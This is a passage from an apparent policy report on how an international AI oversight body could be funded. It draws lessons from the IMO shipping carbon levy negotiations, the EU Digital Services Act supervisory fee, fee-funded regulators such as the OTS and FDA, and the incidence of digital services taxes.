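The mood improved for a time. After a spring 2026 meeting, IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said members were "back on track" but had to rebuild trust, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). Members planned to return to the adoption vote on 4 December.

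In November DiBella set out what the United States would accept instead. The rules would have to treat all technologies equally, including liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter. They could have only one emissions target. Compliance would have to be voluntary, with no mandatory payments, and the IMO could not run a fund that collected and redistributed money.

### The decision of December 2026

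The vote planned for 4 December did not take place. The IMO's environment committee used the day to finish its ordinary meeting, which ended with a three-page outline for new rules. Dominguez told members that the outline was "tangible progress" but also "not agreed text" (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027*, 2026). At a press conference, Dominguez said that negotiators would turn the outline into a legal text and would not reconsider the framework approved in 2025 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

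The outline moves part of the way towards the American position. It replaces the two limits with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. Ships that miss the target could also "invest" in projects that cut shipping emissions instead of paying into a fund. This option developed from an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

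A company could profit from an investment but would never get back a payment to the fund. A company that used dirty fuel might therefore do better financially than one that had paid the fund. An unnamed delegate told Carbon Brief that companies would pick the most profitable projects and that small island states would be the last to benefit.

The committee will hold a one-day session on the new text on 8 April 2027 and meet again in October, when members could also resume the adoption vote. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030, two years later than under the framework. Tonga warned in a written statement that the outline only postponed the main disputes.

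American threats continued during the meeting. DiBella said she had warned the countries where most ships are registered of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan, according to Marine Link's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026). Dominguez gave a different reason for avoiding a vote. Members would still have to write guidelines and set up ways to certify fuels, and he thought forcing a decision that divided them could make this work harder.

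His argument has some force, because a rule that large countries refuse to apply may achieve little. But while countries wait, shipowners keep ordering vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The institute also fears that negotiators will weaken the plan to reach a consensus.

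### The power to tax

Critics of both plans objected that an international body should not have the power to tax. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board called the shipping charge "the ultimate in taxation without representation" (Schuler, 2025, *Wall Street Journal Editorial Board Condemns IMO Carbon Tax*). A resolution introduced in the US House would affirm that no international body may tax American ships or companies without Congress's consent (Office of Congressman Biggs, *Congressman Biggs Introduces Resolution Condemning United Nations Attempt*). Zaritsky and Patrick think the United States objects less to taxing shipping than to taxes its own Treasury neither collects nor spends.

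Supporters reply that the shipping charge is a penalty for missing a fuel standard, not a tax. They can also point out that governments make the IMO's rules and each has one vote. This only partly answers the complaint about representation, because a government could lose the vote and its citizens would still pay, at least through higher prices. Some IMO delegations also argue that the treaty the framework would amend does not allow mandatory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

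The oil levy shows that many countries will let an international body bill their companies directly, but each of them chose to join, and the United States stayed out.

An AI levy would face the same objection in Washington, even if the amount were small. To avoid it, the US government could collect the money itself and pass it on, although Congress could later keep the money, as France did with its ticket levy. Another option would be to charge for a specific service. Congress made an exception for patent fees in 1999, which suggests that American lawmakers might accept a fee for inspecting an AI model more readily than a tax on chips.

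### Who gets the money

Large revenues attract competing claims. Supporters of a currency tax disagreed over whether the money should go to the UN, aid or national budgets. The shipping fund would have had to pay for both clean fuel and help for poorer countries, and might not have had enough for either. Americans would have paid about $15 each a year by 2030, but few American shipowners or clean-fuel producers would have received rewards.

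Supporters of the shipping fund answer that sharing the money helps make the plan fair, because poorer countries did little to cause climate change but would pay more for imports once shipping became more expensive. The prospect of help also gave some of these countries a reason to vote for the plan.

A levy that paid only for AI oversight should cause fewer arguments over who gets the money. Curl's highest estimate for a body that enforces standards, $500 million a year, is 5% of the lower estimate for the shipping fund. If the body split that cost among developers, it would have no surplus to divide, but also no money to offer countries in return for joining. Adding Guterres's fund for AI in poorer countries could win those countries' support, but would bring back the arguments over who gets the money.

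### Moving out of reach

Fear of relocation hurt the financial taxes far more than the shipping charge. Shipowners can register their ships in almost any country, but the ships must still enter ports to deliver cargo. According to Bhatt, countries that adopted the framework could enforce it on every ship that called at their ports, including ships registered in countries that had refused it.

Supporters of a currency tax also argue that it could avoid Sweden's experience if it were collected when trades are settled. Since 2002 traders have settled a large share of the world's currency trades through CLS, a specialized bank in New York. A system like that could deduct the tax wherever the traders were. But the United States could block CLS from collecting it, because the bank operates under American law.

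AI developers could avoid a levy by renting chips abroad, much as Swedish investors avoided a tax on share trading by using brokers in London. Chip designers and large cloud providers could collect the levy wherever the computing took place, but most of them are American too, so relying on them would make the levy depend even more on the US government.

A charge on AI developers' sales to local customers would be the closest equivalent to enforcing a shipping levy in port. Unlike a ship, a developer doesn't have to enter the country to do business there, so governments would need another way to measure its sales and make it pay.

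### One country's refusal

The United States has one vote among the IMO's 176 members and no formal veto, but it delayed the charge by threatening other countries' trade and ships, with help from Saudi Arabia and other oil producers. Supporters say they can go ahead without the United States. According to Carbon Brief, most members still back the framework, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states. Enforcement in port would cover American ships when they traded with those countries.

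Going ahead without the United States would be harder with an AI levy than with the shipping scheme. Most ships could still pay if the United States stayed out, because Americans own only a small share of them. But the largest payers of an AI levy would be mostly American, so the other members could collect from them only through their foreign business. The US government has threatened tariffs over national taxes on digital services and would probably respond similarly to an AI levy.

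The AI industry might also be less willing than shipowners to support an international charge. Shipowners want one set of rules partly because regional authorities already charge them for carbon emissions. Their main trade body, the International Chamber of Shipping, wants the IMO's measures to replace those charges so that shipowners don't pay twice for the same emissions, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). AI developers don't yet face comparable oversight charges, so they have less to gain from a single international one.

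## Regulators paid for by the companies they oversee

The European Commission charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on illegal content and other online risks. The fee is the closest working model for a levy on AI developers, and in August 2026 the Commission brought OpenAI's ChatGPT within its scope.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

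The fee applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 24 at the end of 2025. Each June the European Commission publishes an estimate of what supervising them will cost the following year, including staff, software and outside experts. It divides the total among the services using the formula in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023). A service with 45–54.9 million users counts as 1, a service with 55–64.9 million counts as 1.2, and so on. Companies must pay by the end of December, before the Commission needs to spend the money.

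No company pays more than 0.05% of the worldwide profit that its corporate group made in the previous financial year. If this cap reduces one company's bill, the Commission adds the difference to the other companies' bills, and repeats the calculation until it has charged the full amount. A group that made a loss pays nothing. Suppose three platforms have to share a cost of €4 million:

| Platform | EU users | Counts as | Group profit | Most it can owe | Share by users | Final bill |
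|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | 1 | €1 billion | €0.5 million | €1 million | €0.5 million |
| B | 70 million | 1.4 | Loss | Nothing | €1.4 million | Nothing |
| C | 80 million | 1.6 | €20 billion | €10 million | €1.6 million | €3.5 million |

Platform C's share by users is 40%, but it ends up paying almost 90% of the cost.

The fees came to €45 million for 2024 and €58 million for 2025, according to Bertuzzi's *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* (2025). For 2026 they were €54.8 million, and every company paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). These sums are near the bottom of Curl's range for a body that enforces standards. The Commission spent only €42.6 million on supervision in 2025, partly because it hired staff later than planned.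 It will subtract the €15.7 million surplus from its estimate of costs for 2027.

The EU budget, not the fee, covered the Commission's launch costs from November 2022 to the end of 2023, according to the European Commission (2024). An AI oversight body would also need another source of money until it could send its first bills.

### When a company makes a loss

In the first year, the Commission billed Meta €11 million, while Amazon and Pinterest owed nothing, according to Engadget's *Meta and TikTok sue over paying the EU's fee for policing content*. The Commission based the cap on 2022 profits, and Amazon lost $2.7 billion that year. Meta complained that "some companies pay nothing, leaving others to pay a disproportionate amount". But Meta's bill was about 0.05% of its 2022 profit of $23.2 billion, so the cap had probably reduced its bill too.

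When the Commission consulted on the fee, the trade association CCIA (2023) asked it not to make companies cover amounts that others were too unprofitable to pay. The Commission made them cover those amounts anyway, which protects its budget as long as some of the payers are making large profits.

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of its search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The fee starts to accrue four months after designation, so 2027 will be the first full year it covers. If OpenAI is still losing money then, it will owe nothing, and profitable platforms will pay for the Commission to supervise ChatGPT. These platforms include Google and Meta, which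 offer competing chatbots.

The same formula would work badly for a body that oversaw only the leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing while they made losses, and most of the bill would go to Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Those two companies made a combined profit of about $162 billion in 2024, so a cap of 0.05% of profit would limit their payments to about $81 million a year. That is too little for the $100 million body in the earlier examples. A cap of 0.05% of revenue would work better, because a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $10 million even if it made a loss.

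### Counting users in court

Meta and TikTok both sued over their first bills. They argued that the fee was disproportionate and that the Commission's method was flawed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta and TikTok challenge tech fees in second highest EU court* (2025). The main dispute was over how to count users. Companies counted them in different ways and some kept their figures confidential, so the Commission used estimates from the market research firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb.

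On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both companies' bills. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the judges accepted that the Commission could apply one method to every company and use outside data. But the Commission had described the method only in an annex to each bill, and the DSA required it to use a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The judges did not rule on TikTok's objections to the profit cap or to paying other companies' shares.

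The companies did not get their money back. The court kept the bills in effect until the Commission fixed the problem, because immediate refunds could have left it unable to pay for supervision. The Commission has up to 12 months to do so after the judgment becomes final. That period had not started when the Commission appealed against the Meta ruling in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. The TikTok ruling is also under appeal.

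The Commission has been slow to replace the method. In February 2026 it made the work a lower priority (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, 2026). In August, companies still had no clear rules for counting users (Brandstätter, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, 2026). The number of cases has grown to eleven. Google, Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the adult site Stripchat have also sued. Some of the companies object to the use of group-wide profit (MLex, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*, 2026).

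An AI levy would face similar lawsuits if it charged for something that companies measure differently, such as AI revenue or computing power. Lawmakers could avoid the Commission's mistake by putting the counting method into law before sending the first bill. They should also expect companies to sue over small amounts. Meta sued over €11 million, which was trivial compared with its profits, but a win could save it money every year.

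The fee has not obviously made the Commission lenient. In December 2025 it imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X, which is more than the fees it charged all the platforms for 2025 and 2026 combined. The fine is weak evidence, because X had paid virtually nothing towards the fee, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. But in October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, which do pay. Neither company can escape the Commission's supervision without giving up the EU market.

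### The bank regulator whose banks could leave

American savings banks had more choice over who regulated them. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated them from 1989 to 2011 and was funded by the fees it charged them. A bank could move to a different regulator by changing its legal charter, and the OTS would then lose that bank's fees.

Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, switched regulators to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. Its executives later told the Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as less antagonistic than their previous regulator. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Bank of America bought it.

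Washington Mutual was the OTS's largest payer, supplying 12–15% of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008. A Senate investigation found that OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems at the bank in roughly the same period, but the agency did not force it to fix its lending. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. Another bank, IndyMac, received $18 million from its parent company in May 2008, and an OTS official let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which made the bank look healthier than it was. IndyMac failed that July. Congress voted to abolish the OTS in 2010.

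It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the fees. The OTS's banks specialized in mortgages, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any regulator. Other agencies missed the danger too.

A study of state-chartered banks by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) allows a cleaner comparison because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same banks. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State regulators depend heavily on bank fees, while the federal agencies did not charge these banks for examinations. But the researchers found no evidence that self-interest made state regulators more lenient. They attributed the difference mainly to state regulators' concern for their local economies and partly to a lack of resources.

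An AI developer could choose its regulator, as Countrywide did, if several countries offered to certify its models and each kept the fee. The country with the easiest inspection would attract the most business. A single international body would not face this competition unless large countries stayed outside it and offered their own certificates.

### Drug companies and the FDA

Drug companies that sell in the United States can't choose another regulator, but they negotiate with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over what their fees will pay for. In the early 1990s the agency often took more than two years to review a drug. Congress authorized fees in 1992, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. Industry fees now supply almost half of the FDA's budget and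 about two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs.

The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons hardly changed, from 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

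Other researchers found more cause for concern. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times as high for these drugs as for others. There were few withdrawals, so the estimate is imprecise, and FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter and different colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012.

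In a broader comparison, Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) counted drugs that received a new severe warning or left the market for safety reasons within 16 years. The rate was about 27 in 100 for drugs approved after the fees began, up from 21 in 100 before. Some of the increase may reflect better monitoring of side effects.

Faster approval also helps patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that it saved well over 100,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. By that measure, the deal was worthwhile even if it caused some mistakes.

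Any mistakes are more likely to come from the deadlines than from the source of the money. Congress could have set the same deadlines and used taxes to hire the extra reviewers. But companies paid for faster reviews, and for ten years the law barred the FDA from spending their fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The agency still negotiates deadlines and other goals with industry every five years, and Congress then votes on the result. The current agreement expires in September 2027. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose much of its drug review budget, so the agency can't easily abandon the negotiations.

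AI developers would probably ask for deadlines too, because a delay of a few months could let competitors catch up. A promise to finish each inspection in 30 days might seem reasonable to everyone, but if a model were harder to test than expected, inspectors would have to choose between approving it too early and missing the deadline.

### Royalties from the seabed

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It writes the rules and decides which companies may mine. It currently runs on dues from member states and fees from contractors that explore the seabed. If it allows commercial mining, it will also receive royalties. Under the treaty that created it, members' dues end once other income covers its running costs.

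Members have discussed a royalty of 2% of the value of the metal, rising later to 6%. A mine producing metal worth $1 billion a year would pay $20 million a year at first and $60 million later. The authority runs on little more than $10 million a year, so one such mine could fund all of its work, and members would no longer need to pay dues. Under the treaty, the authority must share any surplus among countries. Both the authority's staff and the governments that vote on mining rules could therefore gain if mining is approved.

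The authority has not yet received any royalties, so there is no evidence of how they would affect its decisions. Even without royalties, critics accused a former secretary-general, Michael Lodge, of being too close to the industry. In 2023 a German official complained that Lodge had sided against countries seeking to slow the approval of mining, which he denied. In 2024 members voted 79 to 34 to replace him with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer.

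The authority also has a rival in the United States, which has never joined the treaty. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the United States for permission to mine in international waters. If the authority is stricter than the United States, it may lose both the royalties and control over the mining.

An AI inspectorate would make the equivalent mistake if it charged a percentage of the revenue from each model it approved. At a rate of 0.5%, rejecting a model expected to earn $10 billion would cost the inspectorate $50 million. Even if inspectors never thought about the money, their managers would have to when they planned the budget.

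### Remedies that regulators have tried

The simplest way to stop income from rising with approvals is an apportioned levy, like the DSA fee and the oil levy. If the EU designates another platform, the Commission gains only the estimated cost of supervising it. The FDA also has a revenue target, adjusted for inflation and workload. It collects 20% of the target from application fees and 80% from annual charges on approved drugs. Companies pay the application fee on submission and do not get it back if the FDA rejects the drug. The Seabed Authority could get most of the same benefit by continuing to fund its own budget from dues and passing all royalties to its members.

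A fixed budget does not protect a regulator if a large payer leaves or refuses to pay, but a reserve can give it time to respond. The FDA aims to keep at least ten weeks of drug-fee spending in reserve, and it used leftover fees to continue reviewing drugs when the federal government shut down in late 2025. An AI body would need a larger reserve because it would have fewer payers. If a developer that owed 40% of a $100 million budget stopped paying, the body would need $40 million to cover the gap for one year.

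Limiting each payer's share can reduce this risk. The UN caps the largest member's share of its regular budget at 22%, and the oil levy's Supplementary Fund once had a similar limit on the share paid by each country's companies. The DSA cap instead limits what a company pays relative to its profit, so one very profitable company can still pay most of the total. With only five leading AI developers paying, a limit on each one's share could not go below 20% without leaving the budget short. A lower limit would require more payers, such as cloud providers and large companies that use AI.

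American audit regulation shows how spreading a regulator's costs across more payers can work. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Four firms audit most large American companies, and any of them would have had considerable influence over the board as a major payer. Congress instead made thousands of listed companies pay most of the cost in proportion to their market value, while auditors pay only small fees. An AI levy could similarly charge developers' business customers for the cost of inspecting developers, although it would be harder to collect.

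Congress has also made it harder for banks to choose a lenient regulator. Since 2010, a bank under a serious enforcement order has generally not been able to switch regulators unless the old and new ones agree on how to deal with its problems. Countries that certify AI models could agree on a similar rule, so that a developer that failed an inspection in one country could not simply apply in another.

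Bargaining is harder to prevent. One approach is to have a separate body set or collect the fee. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, used to rely partly on donations from accounting firms and companies that had to follow its rules. Since 2002 listed companies have paid it a compulsory fee, which the audit board collects and the government's Securities and Exchange Commission reviews each year. The standards board no longer has to ask the industry for money, but companies can still lobby the government to keep the board's budget small.

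### Pressure from governments

Government funding would not make an AI regulator independent either. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies, paid for their own regulator, but Congress had to approve its budget every year. In 2006 the regulator reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had sought legislation to cut the agency's funding until its director was replaced. In 2008, shortly before the government took control of both companies, Congress created a stronger regulator that could set its own fees without an annual vote.

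Even a regulator with a guaranteed income depends on the legislature that guaranteed it. Congress set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to draw money from the Federal Reserve, so that the bureau would not need annual approval for its funding. In July 2025 a later Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

International inspectors can face the same pressure from a single member state. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the treaty. The United States paid 22% of the organization's budget and threatened to withhold its dues. Members voted Bustani out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

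These cases support Faivre and Cen's argument for taxing AI companies to give overseers a steady income. But a levy would not remove American influence over an AI body, because the US government could forbid American companies to pay. It would have to do so openly, through a law or an order to the companies, whereas a government that owes dues can just pay late.

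## Digital services taxes and who ends up paying them

More than a dozen countries tax large internet companies' revenue from local users, even if the companies have no office there. These digital services taxes are the closest existing precedent for taxing AI developers' sales in each country. Companies have passed much of the cost on to their customers, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that introduce such taxes.

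### A tax on sales instead of profit

A digital services tax takes a percentage, usually 2–7%, of a company's local revenue from services such as advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. Britain charges 2% on revenue from social media, search engines and marketplaces, but only if a group earns more than £500 million a year from these services worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. France charges 3% on revenue from advertising, marketplaces and user data, with thresholds of €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. Neither tax clearly covers chatbot subscriptions, so an AI levy would need its own definition of taxable revenue.

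Governments normally tax a company's profit, but under rules dating from the 1920s, tax treaties usually let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh and no office in the country, according to Human Rights Watch. Even when a company does have a local office, that office can pay an affiliate in a low-tax country for software or services until little profit is left to tax.

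Revenue is harder to move if the law ties it to where users are. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a company in country A that buys advertising from a platform in country B. If people in country C see the adverts, country C can tax the platform's revenue, even though neither the buyer nor the seller is there.

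The drawback of taxing revenue is that companies can't deduct their costs. If a company can't raise its prices, a 3% tax takes 10% of its profit when it makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, but 60% when it makes 5 cents. A company that makes a loss still has to pay, which could suit an AI levy while some leading developers are unprofitable.

The tax can also pile up along a supply chain. Suppose a software company pays an AI developer $60 to use a model and sells the finished product for $100. A 3% tax on both sales would come to $4.80, or 4.8% of the final price. Value-added tax (VAT) avoids this by giving businesses credit for the tax on what they buy, which is one reason Hebous and colleagues prefer it to digital services taxes.

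Britain's digital services tax raised £944 million ($1.3 billion) in the 2025–26 tax year, 17% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reported that only 32 companies paid. In the tax's first year, five companies paid about 90% of the total. France's tax raised about €700 million in 2024, and an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale cites a forecast of €881 million for 2026.

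Digital services taxes supply less than 0.1% of total tax revenue in most countries that have them. But Britain's tax alone raises more than twice the $500 million a year at the top of Curl's range for an AI body that enforces standards.

Britain and France put the revenue from their digital services taxes into the general budget. Some countries have narrower charges on streaming services and reserve the money for a specific purpose, as an oversight levy would. France's tax on music streaming helps fund its National Music Centre, and Denmark's charge on video streaming supports Danish films and series.

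### How buyers and sellers split a tax

In a competitive market, how buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax depends on how easily each can change how much they trade, not on which of them the law requires to send the money to the government. Economists measure this ease of adjustment with elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If customers buy 2% less when the price rises by 1%, the elasticity of demand is −2.

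When a small tax comes in, the price that buyers pay goes up and the amount that sellers keep goes down. The two changes add up to the tax. They must also reduce purchases and sales by the same amount, or some goods would go unsold. If *b* is the percentage rise for buyers and *t* is the tax as a percentage of the price, then:

demand elasticity × *b* = supply elasticity × (*t* − *b*)

where the demand elasticity is the absolute value. Solving for *b* and dividing by *t* gives the buyers' share of the tax:

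buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose cloud providers rent out a GPU for $2 an hour, and a government adds a tax of 10 cents. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear three-quarters of the tax. They pay $2.075 an hour and the providers keep $1.975. Buyers pay 3.75% more per hour, so with an elasticity of 1 they rent 3.75% fewer hours. Providers receive 1.25% less per hour, so with an elasticity of 3 they offer 3.75% fewer hours, which matches the fall in demand.

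If customers had better alternatives and their elasticity were 3 instead of 1, they would bear only half of the tax, because the side that can more easily forgo the transaction bears less of it.

### Sellers with market power

This formula is a poor guide to Google or Amazon, which have enough market power to set their own prices. The share of a tax that a monopolist passes on depends on how customers' price sensitivity changes as the price rises. Suppose each extra unit costs the same to supply. If demand is a straight line, customers become more sensitive at higher prices, and the monopolist passes on only half of a per-unit tax. If the demand elasticity is 3 at every price, the monopolist maximizes profit by charging 1.5 times its cost, so a $1 tax raises the price by $1.50. The monopolist still loses profit because it sells less.

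A percentage tax on revenue, by contrast, can leave prices unchanged. If serving another customer costs nothing, a monopolist already charges the price that brings in the most revenue. A 3% tax leaves it with 97% of its revenue at any price, so the same price is still best and the owners bear the whole tax. Hebous and colleagues cite a theoretical study that finds this for platforms with negligible operating costs, but they warn that the result may not hold when platforms compete.

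This is the best economic case for a digital services tax, and it fits AI less well. Each chatbot answer uses chips and electricity, so a developer's costs rise with its sales. A 3% tax on revenue therefore changes the developer's most profitable price as much as a 3.1% increase in the cost of each answer would. A flat annual fee would not change that price, because the developer would owe the same amount however much it sold.

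The effect of a tax on online marketplaces is even harder to predict because they serve both sellers and shoppers. Amazon charges sellers fees and charges shoppers for Prime subscriptions. If a government taxed the seller fees, Amazon might try to earn more from Prime, and could even cut those fees to attract more sellers.

### What companies did

Google did the simplest thing and added the taxes to advertisers' bills. Its surcharges, which Google publishes and Hebous and colleagues also list, are close to the tax rates:

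| Country | Digital services tax | Google's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% |

Amazon and Apple passed on the British tax too, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that opposes these taxes. Michel reports in *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus* that Meta absorbed the cost for years but planned to start charging advertisers "location fees" in several European countries on 1 July 2026.

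A surcharge on a bill does not prove that the customer bears the tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, and an advertiser who knows that Google will add 2% can bid 2% less. To find out who paid, researchers have to compare total prices with what they would have been without the tax.

Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, studied the fees that Amazon charges other sellers to store, pack and deliver their goods. They collected Amazon's published fees from December 2017 to February 2022 in France, Italy, Spain, Britain and Germany. Germany had no digital services tax, so its fees helped show what would have happened in the other countries without one.

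A simple comparison suggested that Amazon passed on about half of the tax. A method that better accounted for the taxes' different starting dates gave higher figures for most countries. Where the tax was 3%, fees rose by about 2.5% in France, 2.4% in Spain and 1.6% in Italy, though the Italian estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. British fees rose by 6.8% after a tax of only 2%, which suggests that something besides the tax was pushing them up. In a revised version, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) conclude that fees rose by roughly the full amount of the tax in most of the countries.

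The 2025 study then looked at what shoppers paid. Amazon owes the tax on the fees it charges other sellers, but not on goods it sells itself. Langenmayr and Muddasani therefore compared the prices of identical products sold by Amazon and by other sellers. After the tax began, the other sellers' prices rose by 0.8–2.6% relative to Amazon's.

Shoppers in France, Spain and Britain therefore paid an extra €1.10 to €2.70 for every €1 Amazon paid in tax (or the same in pounds). The economists suggest that sellers rounded their prices up, or that Amazon raised other fees the study could not observe. In Italy the figure was only €0.20 to €1.10.

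French and Spanish law fixes the price of new books, so sellers there could not easily pass on higher fees, and the study found no effect on book prices. In Britain, where shops can set their own prices, book prices rose about as much as those of other products. This difference makes it more likely that the tax caused at least some of the price increases, although the exact share is much less certain.

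Trade data also suggest that digital services taxes raise prices for customers. Hebous and colleagues compared imports of digital services with imports of other services between 2005 and 2023. After a country introduced the tax, its digital imports fell relative to the others, as they would if prices had risen. But the result does not show how much of the tax customers paid.

In an earlier French forecast, consumers would bear 55% of the country's digital services tax, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies 5%. French airlines also appear to have passed on most of the 2025 increase in the ticket levy.

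Governments have found it hard to stop companies from passing such taxes on to customers. Maryland tried to ban this for its digital advertising tax, but in August 2025 a US appeals court ruled that the ban violated freedom of speech because it controlled how companies tell customers about the effect of taxes on prices, according to Brookings. Canada's broadcasting regulator decided in May 2026 that large streaming services must contribute 15% of their Canadian revenue to local programming. Two weeks later the government ordered a review, partly because it worried about higher subscription prices, according to KPMG.

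### Charging for chips or for model use

The same theory suggests that a levy on AI chips and a levy on the use of AI models would fall on different people, at least at first. Good estimates of how AI customers respond to prices are hard to find, so the elasticities in this table are assumptions:

| Levy | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, first year | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
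| New chips, once factories can expand | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Model use, every seller charged | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Model use, good alternatives exempt | 5 | 5 | 50% |

A chip factory takes years to build, so the number of advanced chips for sale next year is almost fixed. If a worldwide levy made chips more expensive, buyers would want fewer of them, and sellers would have to lower their prices to sell the full supply. Nvidia and its suppliers would bear most of the levy in the first year. Later they could build fewer factories than they otherwise would, and buyers would pay more.

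This prediction could be wrong if Nvidia charges less than customers are willing to pay, for example to keep their loyalty. It could then add the whole levy to its price and still sell every chip.

The levy would also largely miss Nvidia's profits if only a few small countries imposed it. Even if the world's supply of chips is fixed, Nvidia could sell those chips in other countries at the old price, so data centres in the countries with the levy would have to pay nearly all of it.

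A levy on model use would probably fall mainly on customers from the start. Several developers sell similar models, and they can rent more computing power when demand grows. If competition has pushed their prices close to their costs, they have little profit to absorb a levy, and each can raise its prices knowing that its rivals face the same charge.

If customers could avoid the levy by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers, developers would have to absorb more of the levy or lose business. A developer whose model was much better than the free ones would lose fewer customers and could pass on more of the levy.

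Who ends up paying an apportioned levy doesn't change how much money an oversight body receives, and the effect on customers would be tiny. If developers sold $100 billion of AI services a year, a $100 million levy would be 0.1% of their sales, or two cents on a $20 subscription. Who pays matters more if politicians promise voters that AI companies will, because customers who see the levy on their bills may feel misled.

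### The plan to replace the taxes

Several governments described their digital services taxes as temporary. They expected the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to broker a global agreement on taxing the largest multinationals. More than 130 countries endorsed an outline of the agreement in 2021. One part, Pillar One, would have let countries tax a share of the profits of companies that sold to their residents, even if those companies had no local office. In return, countries would have abolished their digital services taxes.

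Pillar One would have applied to groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. The countries where their customers were could have taxed a quarter of the profit above that 10%. A group with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit would have €20 billion of profit above the 10% line, so those countries could tax €5 billion. A country with 4% of the group's sales could tax €200 million of that, raising €50 million at a 25% rate. A 3% digital services tax on the same sales would raise €120 million if all of the sales were taxable.

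The country in this example would lose revenue, but the tax would fall on unusually high profits, so companies would find it harder to pass on. The United States would also have no reason to retaliate. The plan covered fewer than 100 groups and less than 2% of global profits.

The plan failed because it depended on the United States. The treaty needed ratification by at least 30 countries that together were home to about 60% of the affected groups, and it could not reach that share without the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, American companies would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the profits to be shared out. American ratification would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, and many Republicans opposed the plan. Negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for opening the treaty for signature, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the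 OECD agreement had no force in the United States.

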